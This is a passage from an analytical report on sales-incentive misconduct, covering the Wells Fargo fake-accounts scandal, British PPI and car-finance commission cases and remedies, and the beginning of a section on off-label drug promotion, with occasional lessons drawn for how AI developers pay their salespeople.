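The consultancy PwC estimated that employees opened about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts between January 2009 and September 2016. The true number is unknown, and lawyers for former executives have criticised PwC's method, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The direct cost to most customers was small. Of the accounts that customers never funded, only 1.7% incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. By November 2019 the bank had refunded at least $42.9 million to customers.

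The false accounts also added little to the number of products per household, the figure that the bank showed investors. When analysts working for Wells Fargo's directors removed every suspect account identified for 2011–2015, the average of about six fell by at most 0.04. The OCC alleged that unauthorised products inflated this average and raised the share price. Its other explanation is more convincing, given how small the effect was: the pressure to sell also produced more genuine sales, and senior managers tolerated the misconduct as a side effect. The employer in Inderst and Ottaviani's model tolerates misconduct for a similar reason.

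### Commission or the threat of dismissal?

The directors listed payouts but not salaries, so their report does not establish how large variable pay was relative to salary. Four quarters at $800 come to $3,200 a year, although bankers could earn more for profit and customer service. For a banker on a hypothetical salary of $30,000, the $3,200 would add just under 11%, while dismissal would cost her the whole salary.

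The directors' lawyers read 1,341 investigation files on employees who had resigned or lost their jobs. These employees, too, often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned variable pay. The directors noted that such answers may be self-serving, since fear is a more sympathetic motive than greed. But the bank's own investigators had reported the same motive in 2004, long before the scandal gave employees a reason to prepare that answer.

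Employees also had good reason to fear missing their quotas. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales between January 2011 and March 2016, and by the OCC's count it dismissed many more for selling too little over nearly the same period. Its head of investigations testified that a boss would almost certainly notice a missed quota, but that an employee who issued an unauthorised product would very probably not be caught. An honest banker who missed her quota therefore faced a larger expected penalty than a dishonest one who met it.

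The timing is consistent with this but does not separate the two causes. Allegations of improper selling rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, as the quotas became harder to meet. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Both trends reversed once the quotas began to ease in 2013. But the bank also lowered the sales needed to earn variable pay, improved training and came under press scrutiny, so no one can tell how much each change contributed.

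The directors concluded that pressure and quotas were the main cause and that variable pay contributed by giving too much weight to sales. This is probably right for branch employees, though some certainly wanted the money. A senior executive who read 19 complaints in September 2016 thought at least half involved both pressure and greed.

Variable pay may have done more harm among executives than among bankers. The OCC alleged that Tolstedt's awards, worth millions of dollars a year, explicitly took record cross-selling into account. She could have lowered the quotas, but she had far more to lose from lower sales than a banker hoping for another $300 a quarter.

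A bank or AI developer that abolished commission but still dismissed people for missing a quota would therefore keep much of the danger. But the Wells Fargo case does not show that commission is harmless when it makes up half of a seller's income, as in the hypothetical software plan described earlier, because the bankers' payouts were probably too small a share of their income to test that.

### Who knew, and why they did not act

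In August 2004, the bank's investigators reported that cases of "gaming", or manipulating sales figures, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. They found that employees cheated because they felt they could not meet their quotas otherwise and feared for their jobs. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing quotas, and that it stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

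The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and the division's human resources staff received this report, but a memorandum to Tolstedt that December left out its content. The investigators appear to have worked without interference, but they could only recommend dismissals and had no power over the quotas. Their later reports to management gave the number of cases but apparently no causes or remedies.

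Branch and regional managers were the first check on bankers, and most had their own sales targets. Junior employees often said that branch managers had directed the misconduct or given them bad advice. There is less evidence against managers further up. Only nine of the 1,341 files include an accusation that a district manager explicitly ordered the misconduct.

Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, and members of her team warned in 2012 that the quotas were producing worthless accounts. Regional leaders also asked the division to stop giving credit for second checking accounts. The division's leaders thought the regional leaders were bargaining for easier quotas. That suspicion had some basis, because salespeople do bargain this way, but it made the people who knew most about the problem the easiest to ignore. When Stevens took her concerns to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael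 Loughlin, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him.

The division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary reporting line to the central risk department. From 2012 she was responsible for the team that searched account data for misconduct. According to the OCC, about 30,000 employees a month showed activity that could indicate simulated funding. From July 2014 the team referred only the most suspicious 0.01% for investigation, about three people a month. In April 2015 a lower threshold raised this to between 15 and 18 a month.

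Some of the 30,000 may not have cheated, since a suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation. But with that threshold the bank could not find out how many employees had cheated. A former head of its financial crimes department testified that he told Russ Anderson the threshold controlled the number of people identified rather than the risk. He said she replied that a much broader search would identify more people than her team could reasonably handle.

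Wells Fargo's directors credited her with helping to improve detection, but found that she had played down the problem and kept information from others. She has consistently denied the OCC's allegations.

The central risk department saw part of the problem, but its head, Loughlin, could not order a division to change anything. In September 2012 he asked the Community Bank to explain its quotas to the bank's senior risk committee. The presentation was full of jargon. When he then asked about staff turnover, Tolstedt objected and he postponed the discussion. In April 2014 he learned that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1,000 people for improper sales the previous year.

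Yet Loughlin later became convinced that the division was improving. In February 2015 his department lowered the risk rating for sales practices from high to medium, and he and the head of human resources advised the board not to cut anyone's 2014 pay over the issue. Three months later the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank.

**Human resources** had the same structural weakness, because the division's head of HR, Debra Paterson, reported to Tolstedt. In 2011 Paterson began a project to find the causes of the misconduct. The project's leader recommended that the bank stop raising quotas, abolish targets for tellers' referrals and consider changing variable pay. The division kept the referral targets and lowered its 2013 quotas only slightly, but it more readily accepted the project's ideas for training and monitoring.

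In February 2013 Hope Hardison, the head of the central human resources department, received a table showing 935 resignations and dismissals over sales misconduct in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012. She did not recall studying it in detail.

Later that year, after articles in the *Los Angeles Times*, Hardison worried that the bank was firing people without asking why they cheated. The bank then paused its search of account data for at least six months, although this was its only tool for finding misconduct without waiting for a complaint. The directors described the pause as an attempt to find the cause of the cheating, while the OCC alleged that the purpose was to limit dismissals, and both could be true.

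Wells Fargo's lawyers first encountered the problem through employee dismissals. In 2002 almost an entire branch in Colorado took part in a scheme that included issuing debit cards without customers' consent. The bank's insurance normally required it to dismiss dishonest employees, so it obtained an exception and avoided losing most of the branch's staff. By 2011 its employment lawyers recognised sales pressure as a root cause, but they generally focused on the cost of lawsuits by dismissed employees. In 2013 they calculated that all such cases over the previous year and a half had settled for less than $1 million in total.

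The general counsel, James Strother, reported to the chief executive and sat on committees that received figures on misconduct. His department continued to see the cases as employees cheating the bank's bonus scheme, even though many involved accounts opened in customers' names. The lawyers therefore considered the cases a minor expense and saw little need to alert the board.

**Internal audit** was independent, unlike the other control functions. David Julian, the chief auditor from 2012, reported to a committee of the board. But the auditors saw their job as checking that processes worked, and did not generally look for causes. In December 2013 they gave the division's handling of sales misconduct their highest rating, "Effective", because it identified and investigated violations and dismissed the people responsible, which meant that a rising number of dismissals could count as evidence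 that the system was working.

The auditors reviewed the pay plans in 2012 and found them adequately balanced between sales, service and quality. They relied mainly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers. That July the head of security, Michael Bacon, warned Julian and others of a spike in serious cases and wrote that Russ Anderson often minimised bad news. The auditors did not follow up, and one said he had assumed that Bacon was doing so. Julian later told the OCC that, in hindsight, he would rate the controls of 2012–2016 as unsatisfactory, the lowest grade.

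The board depended on what these people told it. Papers for its audit committee had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, but among many other matters and without special emphasis. Management first presented the misconduct to the directors as a significant risk in early 2014, after the newspaper articles, and then assured them that the situation was improving.

In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed and was told 230, a figure from a single investigation. The actual totals, including resignations, were 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. During a conference call, someone deleted from a draft a statement that the bank dismissed about 1% of branch employees for such misconduct. None of the participants the directors' lawyers interviewed could remember why. The lawyers concluded from emails that Russ Anderson had probably argued, with Tolstedt's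 support, that the percentage was unreliable.

The directors learned the total of about 5,300 from the bank's settlement with regulators in September 2016, but they had enough information to act sooner. In December 2015 two of them told the chief executive, John Stumpf, that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division effectively, but she stayed until the following July. In February 2016 the board's pay committee accepted Stumpf's advice to treat her like the other senior executives. The directors later admitted they should have pushed harder for her removal and demanded more detailed plans from management.

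### One per cent a year

Senior managers reassured themselves that a few bad employees were breaking the rules and that the bank was catching them. When Stumpf and Tolstedt learned in 2013 that the bank dismissed about 1% of the division's workforce each year for improper sales, they took this as a sign that the other 99% were following the rules. Raphaelson was astonished that the figure was so low. As late as May 2015, Stumpf wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic."

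The 1% figure included only employees the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in 20, for example, 20% of employees would have been cheating. The bank also dismissed a new 1% every year, so the share who had ever cheated had to be higher. Each replacement faced the same quota. At least 30% of the division's employees left in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015, so many bankers were inexperienced. The top sellers often became managers.

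Employees tried to explain this to senior management. Complaints to the bank's ethics hotline rose every year from 2006 to 2014, and nearly half of the hotline cases under investigation concerned sales. The OCC quoted a 2012 letter to Tolstedt and Strother in which an employee wrote that management had raised quotas to the "must cheat to achieve" level. The employee asked them not to investigate the local branch or region, because the fault lay with upper management. But the bank's investigators examined individual employees, and that procedure did not suit complaints about the quota itself.

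It remains unclear whether the bank punished people for complaining. By April 2017 the directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and unfinished. They approached 11 former employees, and three agreed to talk. The bank's outside lawyers had also examined files on 885 people. Some had given their names to the hotline and were disciplined within a year, and others had told the press that the bank retaliated against them. Eight of these files raised concerns, and the directors' lawyers were still reviewing them when the report appeared. This is weak evidence either way, because few potential witnesses spoke and a manager can punish an employee without recording the reason.

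### Penalties and forfeitures

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city of Los Angeles. A court approved a $142 million settlement with customers in 2018. The bank ended sales quotas in its branches and based its new variable pay on customer service.

The board cancelled or recovered more than $180 million of senior managers' pay. Tolstedt lost unvested shares worth about $19 million and options worth $47.3 million. Stumpf lost $41 million in unvested shares, and the board decided to recover about $28 million that the bank had paid him in March 2016. Eight other senior executives, including the heads of risk, law, human resources and audit, lost about $32 million in total.

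Of these sums, the bank had already paid out only Stumpf's $28 million. The rest was mostly pay the executives had not yet received, and cancelling it is much easier than getting money back. The board also acted only after the public scandal. When the bank first cut pay over sales misconduct, early in 2016, it took 1% to 3% of variable pay from managers below the top level. A clawback rule does little to deter misconduct if the people applying it accept the division's own account of its progress.

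Regulators restricted the bank for much longer. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in February 2025 that a regulatory order had ended, the tenth to end since 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Exits Scandal-Era Consent Order as Fed Verdict Looms* (2025) reported that the Federal Reserve's limit on the bank's growth was still in force then.

The OCC also pursued 11 former executives personally. Eight of them, including Tolstedt, settled for a total of $43,175,000. Stumpf paid $17.5 million, Strother $3.5 million and Loughlin $1.25 million. In another group of settlements (OCC, 2020), Raphaelson paid $925,000 and accepted a ban from banking, and Tracy Kidd, Paterson's successor in human resources, paid $350,000. Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges, and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

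Russ Anderson, Julian and another senior auditor, Paul McLinko, fought their cases. An administrative judge from OFIA, the office that supplies judges for such cases, heard evidence over 38 days and recommended penalties in December 2022. The judge's summary, OFIA's *Executive Summary* (2022), listed five conditions that led to the charges, including misconduct that threatened the bank's safety, soundness and reputation.

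The OCC (2025) announced its final decisions on 14 January 2025. It found that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the pay programme, set up effective controls or pass on known risks, and had given examiners false or incomplete information. It also found that the auditors had failed to plan work that would detect the misconduct. The penalties, which the OCC (2025) listed two days later, were much higher than those the OCC (2020) had first sought. All three defendants appealed to federal courts, and the OCC settled before either court ruled.

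| Former executive | Penalty sought, January 2020 | Penalty ordered, January 2025 | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, division risk officer | $5 million | $10 million | $0 (October 2025) |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 (April 2025) |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 (April 2025) |

The OCC (2025) said the auditors' settlements resolved its cases against them. Russ Anderson's terms were more favourable. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set aside the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) against her and ended her ban from working in banking. She admitted nothing, but must show the order to any bank that offers her a relevant position. The order states that it is not a ruling on the merits, so the settlement neither confirms the allegations nor clears her of them.

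Russ Anderson told American Banker that the fall from $10 million to nothing "tells you everything you need to know". One of her lawyers called the administrative process the most unfair he had experienced in a US courtroom. The OCC replied that all its actions were justified, and that she had also lost millions of dollars in pay. The judge, by then retired, defended the process and noted that the defendants could appeal to the federal courts. He guessed that the OCC had settled because it expected little support from those courts.

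She also defended the bank's record, arguing that every US bank is a sales organisation, that some employees will always misbehave, and that Wells Fargo was in some cases better than its rivals at catching them. She pointed out that 5,300 dismissals over five years, in a network of 6,000 branches, came to fewer than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is correct, but the number of dismissals depends on how hard the bank looked for misconduct. The investigators' 2004 report partly supports her, since it described two other banks that had dismissed employees over sales incentives. But both had greatly reduced those dismissals by changing their incentive programmes, which Wells Fargo put off for another 12 years.

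One of the OCC's allegations concerned Russ Anderson's statement to examiners in February 2015 that no one lost their job for missing a sales goal. The OCC counted 8,520 such dismissals, which is strong evidence that the statement was not true of the whole period. However, two witnesses told the directors' lawyers that the division's human resources staff had instructed managers in about 2013 or 2014 to stop these dismissals. Russ Anderson also argued that the OCC had paid little attention to sales practices before the Los Angeles lawsuit of May 2015. The OCC did formally warn the division that April, but more than a year after the newspaper articles.

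## Payment protection insurance and car finance in Britain: disclosing, limiting and banning commission

British regulators have tried to reduce the harm from commission by requiring sellers to disclose it, pressing firms to redesign their staff's pay, and banning commission on some products. Much of this followed two scandals, one over insurance sold with loans and the other over loans sold with cars. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) dealt with much of the first. In April 2013 it became the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has dealt with the second.

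### Insurance sold with a loan

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if she falls ill, has an accident or loses her job. Banks and brokers sold it with mortgages, credit cards and personal loans. They often added a single premium to the loan, so the customer paid interest on the insurance too. The customer was thinking about the loan, rarely had a rival quote for the insurance, and might believe that the lender would turn her down without it.

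Selling payment protection insurance could be very profitable. In *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a borrower who had paid a premium of £5,780. The broker took £1,870 and the lender £2,280, which left £1,630 for the insurer that carried the risk. Commission therefore made up almost 72% of the premium, and nobody had told the borrower how much it was.

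Some firms passed part of this money on to their sales staff. At one firm, staff could earn a bonus of up to 100% of their basic salary for selling loans and PPI, but only if at least half of their customers bought PPI. A seller just short of half could gain or lose her whole bonus depending on whether her next few customers bought PPI.

Many sellers failed to make clear that the insurance was optional. Others sold it to people who could not have claimed, such as self-employed borrowers whose policies excluded them. Martin Wheatley, then the FCA's chief executive, wrote in its *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2014) that bonuses "certainly helped to drive widespread mis-selling". But lenders made so much from PPI that they would have wanted staff to sell it even if they had paid them flat salaries.

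By the FCA's count, firms paid customers about £38 billion in PPI redress between January 2011 and the end of 2019. The total includes interest, and refunds to some customers whose only complaint was the hidden commission, so it does not measure the harm that bonuses did. Employers paid the redress years after their sellers had collected bonuses on the sales. An FSA *Final Notice* (2013) fined companies in Lloyds Banking Group £4.3 million for paying PPI redress late.

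### Risky pay at 20 firms out of 22

Between September 2010 and September 2011 the FSA examined how 22 banks, building societies, insurers and investment firms paid their sales staff. It announced the results in 2012 and published them with its final guidance in *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013). Twenty of the firms had pay features that made mis-selling more likely, and at six of them the risk was significant. Of the 20, 11 did not control the risk properly, five had lesser shortcomings and four had adequate checks.

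The FSA was most critical of the "retrospective accelerator", under which a seller who passes a quota earns a higher rate on everything she has already sold in that period. At one firm this could increase a month's bonus up to eightfold. The FSA thought it very unlikely that a firm could control the resulting risk. The hypothetical software plan described earlier has a similar flaw, since it pays 5% on all sales to date once the salesperson reaches $1.5 million.

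The FSA also listed ordinary accelerators, which raise the rate only on later sales, among the features that significantly increase the risk. Its list included salaries that rise and fall with sales, pay made up entirely of commission, and much larger rewards for one product than for another. One firm offered up to £10,000 each to the first 21 people who reached a sales target. Another reviewed salaries every quarter, and an adviser there cut corners to rush through six sales in the last few days of the quarter to avoid a pay cut.

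Most firms checked their sellers' work, but many checked the wrong things. Reviewers read files that the sellers had written, which seldom showed what they had left out of the conversation. Managers who earned bonuses on their team's sales helped to check those sales. One firm doubled the monthly bonus of anyone who made no more than one mistake, and it treated withholding key information about the product as no worse than getting the customer's name wrong.

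Clawback did not necessarily deter sellers either. One seller kept a £40,000 bonus after her firm took back £19,000, and the firm could not explain why so many of her customers had cancelled.

The FSA preferred checks on what customers were told and what they understood. A firm can record sales calls, send in reviewers who pose as customers, or telephone real customers afterwards to ask what they understood. On one recorded call, FSA staff heard two sellers agree to overcharge a customer so that one of them could meet a target, which a file review would not have found. An AI developer could similarly have a reviewer talk to the customer's staff about the intended use without the salesperson present.

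### How Lloyds raised and cut its advisers' pay

In December 2013 the FCA fined Lloyds TSB Bank and Bank of Scotland, both part of Lloyds Banking Group, £28,038,800, a record according to the BBC's *Lloyds bank fined record £28m for 'serious failings'*. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) covers branch advisers at Lloyds TSB, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, who sold investments and protection insurance such as life cover. The FCA fined the banks for poor control of sales pay between January 2010 and March 2012, and did not have to establish how many products they had mis-sold.

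Lloyds TSB placed its advisers in six salary tiers, from £18,200 to £72,600 a year. An adviser in one of the middle tiers earned £33,706 and could move up a tier if she sold 138% of her quota for three quarters in a row. From January 2011, if she consistently sold less than 90% of her quota over nine months, the bank could cut her salary to £25,927 for at least nine months, which would cost her more than £5,800. In 2011 about 14% of Lloyds TSB's advisers dropped a tier.

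She could also earn a monthly bonus, calculated on her sales over the previous three months:

| Sales as a share of quota | Individual bonus for the month |
|---|---|
| 99% | £0 |
| 100% | £420 |
| 102% | £477 |
| 138% | £1,488 |

The last 1% before the quota was therefore worth £420, while the next 2% was worth only £57. If the adviser had also sold enough of each type of product, the sale that took her to 100% could bring in about £980, or 35% of a month's salary. The bank called this a "champagne bonus". Advisers could see their sales every day and their progress towards the quota at least weekly, so they knew when they were close.

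In 2010, bonuses at Halifax and Bank of Scotland averaged about 60% of basic salary, so variable pay was probably a much larger share of income than at Wells Fargo. But the three brands checked their sales differently, so the FCA's figures cannot show whether advisers with larger bonuses gave worse advice.

The group relied mainly on what it called a "risk gateway", a test that advisers had to pass to receive a bonus or promotion. It did not stop a product from reaching the customer. At Lloyds TSB, advisers failed if they collected 75 risk points across ten measures. Until July 2011, unsuitable advice could add at most 25 points, so an adviser could pass even if every sale was unsuitable.

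Even 25 points were hard to reach because the bank assumed that any sale it had not checked by hand was suitable. If an adviser made 100 sales and the bank checked two and failed both, it recorded a pass rate of 98%.

The gateway also rewarded selling. An adviser who sold very little received 40 points for poor "sales competence", while one who sold a lot received only two. Suppose an adviser had the maximum 25 points for unsuitable advice, 25 for complaints, and none on any other measure except sales competence. She would score 90 and lose her bonus if she sold very little, but would score 52 and keep it if she sold a lot, even if the additional sales were also unsuitable.

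At some point in the period, 229 Lloyds TSB advisers received a bonus even though every one of their sales that the bank had checked had failed. The FCA cautioned that an adviser's result could be based on a single file, and that some of the failed sales were only potentially unsuitable. A later review of 420 of the riskiest advisers across the group projected from early results that 14% of the files would prove unsuitable once reviewers had contacted the customers. The rate among all advisers was probably lower.

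Halifax provided better evidence of motive. It examined 31 advisers who had avoided dropping a salary tier by selling more in June 2011, and had concerns about four of them. One, who also owed the bank nearly £5,000 in bonuses paid in advance, had sold insurance to himself, his wife and a colleague in the last week of the quarter.

The committee responsible for the pay plans tracked how many advisers failed the gateway but did not understand how much bad advice an adviser could give and still pass. Dismissal figures reassured Wells Fargo's executives in much the same way.

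### The dealer who set the interest rate

Most people who finance a car arrange the loan at the dealership. The dealer passes the application to a lender, and the lender pays the dealer commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer also helped set the customer's interest rate and earned more when the rate was higher. In one common version, called "reducing difference in charges", the lender set a maximum rate. The dealer could offer a lower rate, but doing so reduced the dealer's commission.

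The FCA's *Our work on motor finance final findings*, published in March 2019, puts the extra cost of a typical £10,000 loan at about £1,100 where the dealer earned higher commission under the reducing model. According to the law firm CMS's *FCA publishes final findings on motor finance review*, that raised the interest over four years by half, which implies about £3,300 of interest instead of £2,200. The FCA estimated that, across lenders with around 60% of the market, discretionary models could be costing customers £300 million a year more than flat fees would.

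These figures come from comparing loans, not from an experiment. The FCA adjusted for credit score, loan size and loan length, but customers who got high rates could also have differed in ways it did not record, such as how hard they bargained. Still, commission is a likely explanation for the high rates, because the dealer chose the rate and was paid for choosing a high one. Overcharging is a different harm from selling an unsuitable loan, because a customer could get exactly the loan she wanted and still pay too much.

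From 28 January 2021 the FCA banned commission that depended on the interest rate the dealer set. Dealers could still earn other kinds of commission. The ban did not help people who had already borrowed, and their claims went to the courts.

In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for three car buyers whose dealers had received commission they did not know about or had not properly agreed to. The Supreme Court reversed most of that decision on 1 August 2025. It held that a car dealer arranging a loan is pursuing its own commercial interests and does not owe the buyer undivided loyalty. But one of the three, Johnson, still won because the court found the relationship between borrower and lender unfair under the Consumer Credit Act, the ground on which the borrower in *Plevin* had also relied. The commission came to 25% of the amount lent and 55% of the total charge for credit, and Johnson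 did not know that the dealer had agreed to give one lender first refusal.

### A redress scheme on hold

The FCA set up an industry-wide compensation scheme on 30 March 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *FCA Finalises Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme* (2026), traces it to the same idea of "unfair relationships". The scheme covers about 12.1 million loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. The average payment would be around £830, according to Financial Reporter's *Tightened eligibility but higher payouts*, and lenders would pay £7.5 billion in total if three-quarters of eligible customers took part. Running the scheme would cost another £1.6 billion, or 21p for every pound paid to customers.

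Customers in a position close to Johnson's would get back the whole commission with interest. The others would get the average of the commission and an estimate of what they had overpaid, plus interest, according to Grant Thornton's *FCA motor finance redress scheme*.

The consumer group Consumer Voice and three lenders, belonging to Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole, challenged the scheme. The lenders accused the FCA of working backwards to justify it (Norman, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*, 2026). On 2 July the Upper Tribunal, which is hearing the case, suspended parts of the scheme on terms agreed by the FCA and the challengers (FCA, *Motor finance consumer redress scheme*, 2026). Lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation under the scheme until the case ends.

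On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when calculating how much customers had overpaid. Wraight (2026) reported in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* that the correction should change the average payment by less than £10. The FCA also asked Barclays to pause the settlement offers it had been making on its own. The tribunal hearing of the challenge to the scheme is due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. Wraight (2026) explained in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* that the FCA is planning on the assumption that, if the tribunal strikes the scheme down, there will be no replacement and lenders will answer complaints one by one.

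### Telling the customer

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and the easiest to defend, because sellers can still earn commission and customers can object to it. The British record is discouraging, however. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) describes lenders that broke the law by failing to disclose important information. A disclosure rule relies on firms to reveal information they profit from withholding, and many of them withheld it for years.

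Full compliance might not have helped much either. To judge the loan, a buyer who learns that the dealer will earn £600 also needs to know what another lender would charge, at a moment when she wants to drive the car home. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar found that Indian insurance agents who had to disclose their commission on one product recommended others instead. The FCA's 2019 consultation on car finance, *Motor finance discretionary commission models and consumer credit commission disclosure*, dealt with the commission models themselves as well as with what firms tell customers.

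The strongest argument for disclosure may be legal. In both scandals, customers had a claim against the lender because commission was not disclosed, and the prospect of paying billions gives lenders a reason to care about hidden commission. Only people who were party to the contract have such a claim, so it would not help outsiders harmed by a customer's AI system.

### Changing the pay plan

In 2013 the FCA checked whether firms had acted on the guidance about sales pay. It visited all the largest retail banks and collected answers from more than 400 other firms about nearly 800 pay plans. All the largest banks had replaced their plans or changed them considerably, and three had removed the direct link to sales from some or all of theirs. Fewer than 10% of the largest banks' remaining sales-based plans had one of the features the regulator considered most risky.

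The change was smaller at the other firms, where 56% of plans still had at least one such feature, though many firms had removed some or planned to. The FCA estimated that about one firm in ten with a sales team had risky pay and did not appear to be controlling it.

Some of the new bonus plans differed less from the old ones than they appeared to. Many firms had adopted a "balanced scorecard", which bases a bonus on several measures. One firm gave four measures equal weight: sales, independent checks on the quality of sales, cancellations and complaints, and customer service. But FCA staff saw many scorecards in which sales still determined more than half of the bonus. Managers with discretion over the rest could also favour their best sellers.

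A more useful idea was to aim checks at the weak points in the pay plan. One firm, which paid salespeople more once they reached a quarterly target, identified those who had just reached or narrowly missed it and examined their sales from the preceding weeks. An AI developer could easily do the same, since it already knows which contract took each salesperson past the target.

This is fairly good evidence that a regulator can change how firms pay people, although most of the firms reported their own plans. The FCA did not measure whether customers then bought fewer unsuitable products. The loan-officer experiments described earlier are better evidence that redesigned pay improves decisions.

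It is also unclear whether such changes last. Lloyds TSB abolished one form of automatic demotion in 2004 after an internal review of how it treated customers, then introduced a milder version in 2011 without considering why it had dropped the first. In 2014 the FCA wondered whether firms would keep their new plans if profits fell, and whether managers would replace bonuses with the kind of pressure to meet sales targets that Wells Fargo's branch staff faced.

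### Banning the commission

The ban on commission for investment advice took effect on 31 December 2012 as part of the Retail Distribution Review. Before then, the company that made an investment product usually paid the adviser who recommended it. Advisers have since had to agree a fee with the customer. The ban did not cover mortgages or most life insurance, and advice firms could still pay their own staff based on what they sold. Before the ban began, the FSA warned that firms could still mis-sell without commission if they paid staff by sales targets, as Mortgage Solutions reported in *FSA warns firms on mis-sales risk of incentivised pay* (2012).

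The consultancy Europe Economics evaluated the ban for the FCA in *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014). Its clearest finding was that sales of products that had paid high commission fell, while sales of products that had paid little or none rose, as one would expect if commission had been biasing the advice. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commission, but some customers paid more for advice than they had paid through commission.

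Britain had no comparison group, because the ban covered all advisers at once. The same package required advisers to hold higher qualifications, and investors were moving towards cheaper funds for other reasons. The shift away from high-commission products is still the best British evidence that a ban changes what sellers recommend. The evidence on price is weaker. In its 2020 evaluation, the FCA found little sign that advisers competed on price.

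Critics of the ban mainly object that it left people without advice. If a recommendation costs an adviser £600 to produce, the adviser will lose money on a customer with £10,000 to invest who will pay no more than 3%, or £300. Several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers around the time of the ban, though regulators' fines and the new qualifications also gave them reasons to stop. Europe Economics found little evidence that advice had become much less available overall. But the *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the Treasury and the FCA, concluded that advice was often too expensive for people with small sums. The share of adults who took advice rose a little between 2017 and 2020 but was still below one in ten.

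How much this matters depends on what the lost advice was worth. Commission hid the price of advice without reducing the cost of giving it, and customers who bought expensive products helped to pay for advice to those who bought nothing. Some people who refuse to pay a visible fee are missing advice that would have helped them, while others have avoided a sales pitch and may be better off without it, like the naive customers in Inderst and Ottaviani's model.

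The 2021 ban on discretionary commission was much narrower, and there is less sign that it drove customers out of the market. Lenders provided a record £41 billion of motor finance in 2025, according to Wraight. This is weak evidence, because the total would rise with car prices even if fewer people could borrow, but dealers clearly had enough reason to keep arranging loans. The ban let them keep earning commission and only stopped them from increasing it at the customer's expense.

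The nearest equivalent in AI sales would be to pay salespeople commission on a contract, but not on any revenue that depends on a weaker safeguard or a wider permission. A complete ban on commission would probably leave fewer customers unserved in AI than it did in investment advice, because small firms can already buy access online. Hospitals and public bodies that need help to use the product at all would be most at risk of neglect.

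## Off-label drug promotion: selling beyond the approved use

A drug company's salespeople can do worse damage than the British sellers who cost borrowers money through the wrong insurance or overpriced car loans. They sell to doctors, who choose medicines that other people take and that insurers or the government usually pay for, so the person most at risk has no part in the sale. Unlike a bank account, a medicine also has an official statement of what it is for, which makes it easier to tell when a salesperson has gone too far.

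### Why the label restricts the company but not the doctor

Before selling a new medicine in the United States, a company must use clinical trials to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for each intended use. The FDA-approved label lists those uses, the dose and the known risks. Doctors may still prescribe most drugs "off-label", meaning for another illness, at another dose or to patients outside the approved group, such as children. They can have good reasons to do so, for example when no company has run a trial for a rare disease or when a patient has tried every approved treatment without success.

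Off-label promotion means marketing a medicine for a use that the regulator has not approved. Manufacturers are not free to do this, and US law deals with it through the drug's label. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States*, which prosecutors filed in June 2004 in the case of the epilepsy drug Neurontin, explains that a drug is "misbranded" if its label lacks directions for a use the manufacturer intends. A court can infer that intention from what a salesperson tells a doctor. Without such a rule, a company could test a drug for one illness and then sell it for all the others. Few companies would run more trials than they had to, because trials are expensive and sometimes fail.

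Companies may still share scientific information about unapproved uses, and the FDA has recently given them more room to do so. Under guidance completed in January 2025, a company can send doctors journal reprints, clinical guidelines and reference texts on such uses, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). It need not wait for a doctor to ask. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses (SIUU)* (2025) describes the final version as a further expansion of what companies may volunteer. If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use", as RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* quotes the agency. The companies in the cases below broke earlier, stricter rules.

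Some companies and judges think restricting off-label promotion violates free speech rights. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted the sleep drug Xyrem for unapproved uses. The majority held that the government could not prosecute him merely for speaking truthfully about uses doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for. False or misleading promotion remains illegal.

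The free-speech argument is strongest when a salesperson's statement is true and complete and the doctor can judge it. Some off-label uses turn out to work, and patients benefit if doctors hear of them early. But a salesperson with a quota has a reason to mention a favourable study and leave out unfavourable ones, and a busy doctor may not discover the omission. Neurontin's makers promoted it for a kind of nerve pain, a use the FDA later approved, and also for bipolar disorder, for which a placebo had worked at least as well. A doctor could not have told from the sales pitch alone which claim was sound.

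### What whistleblowers reported

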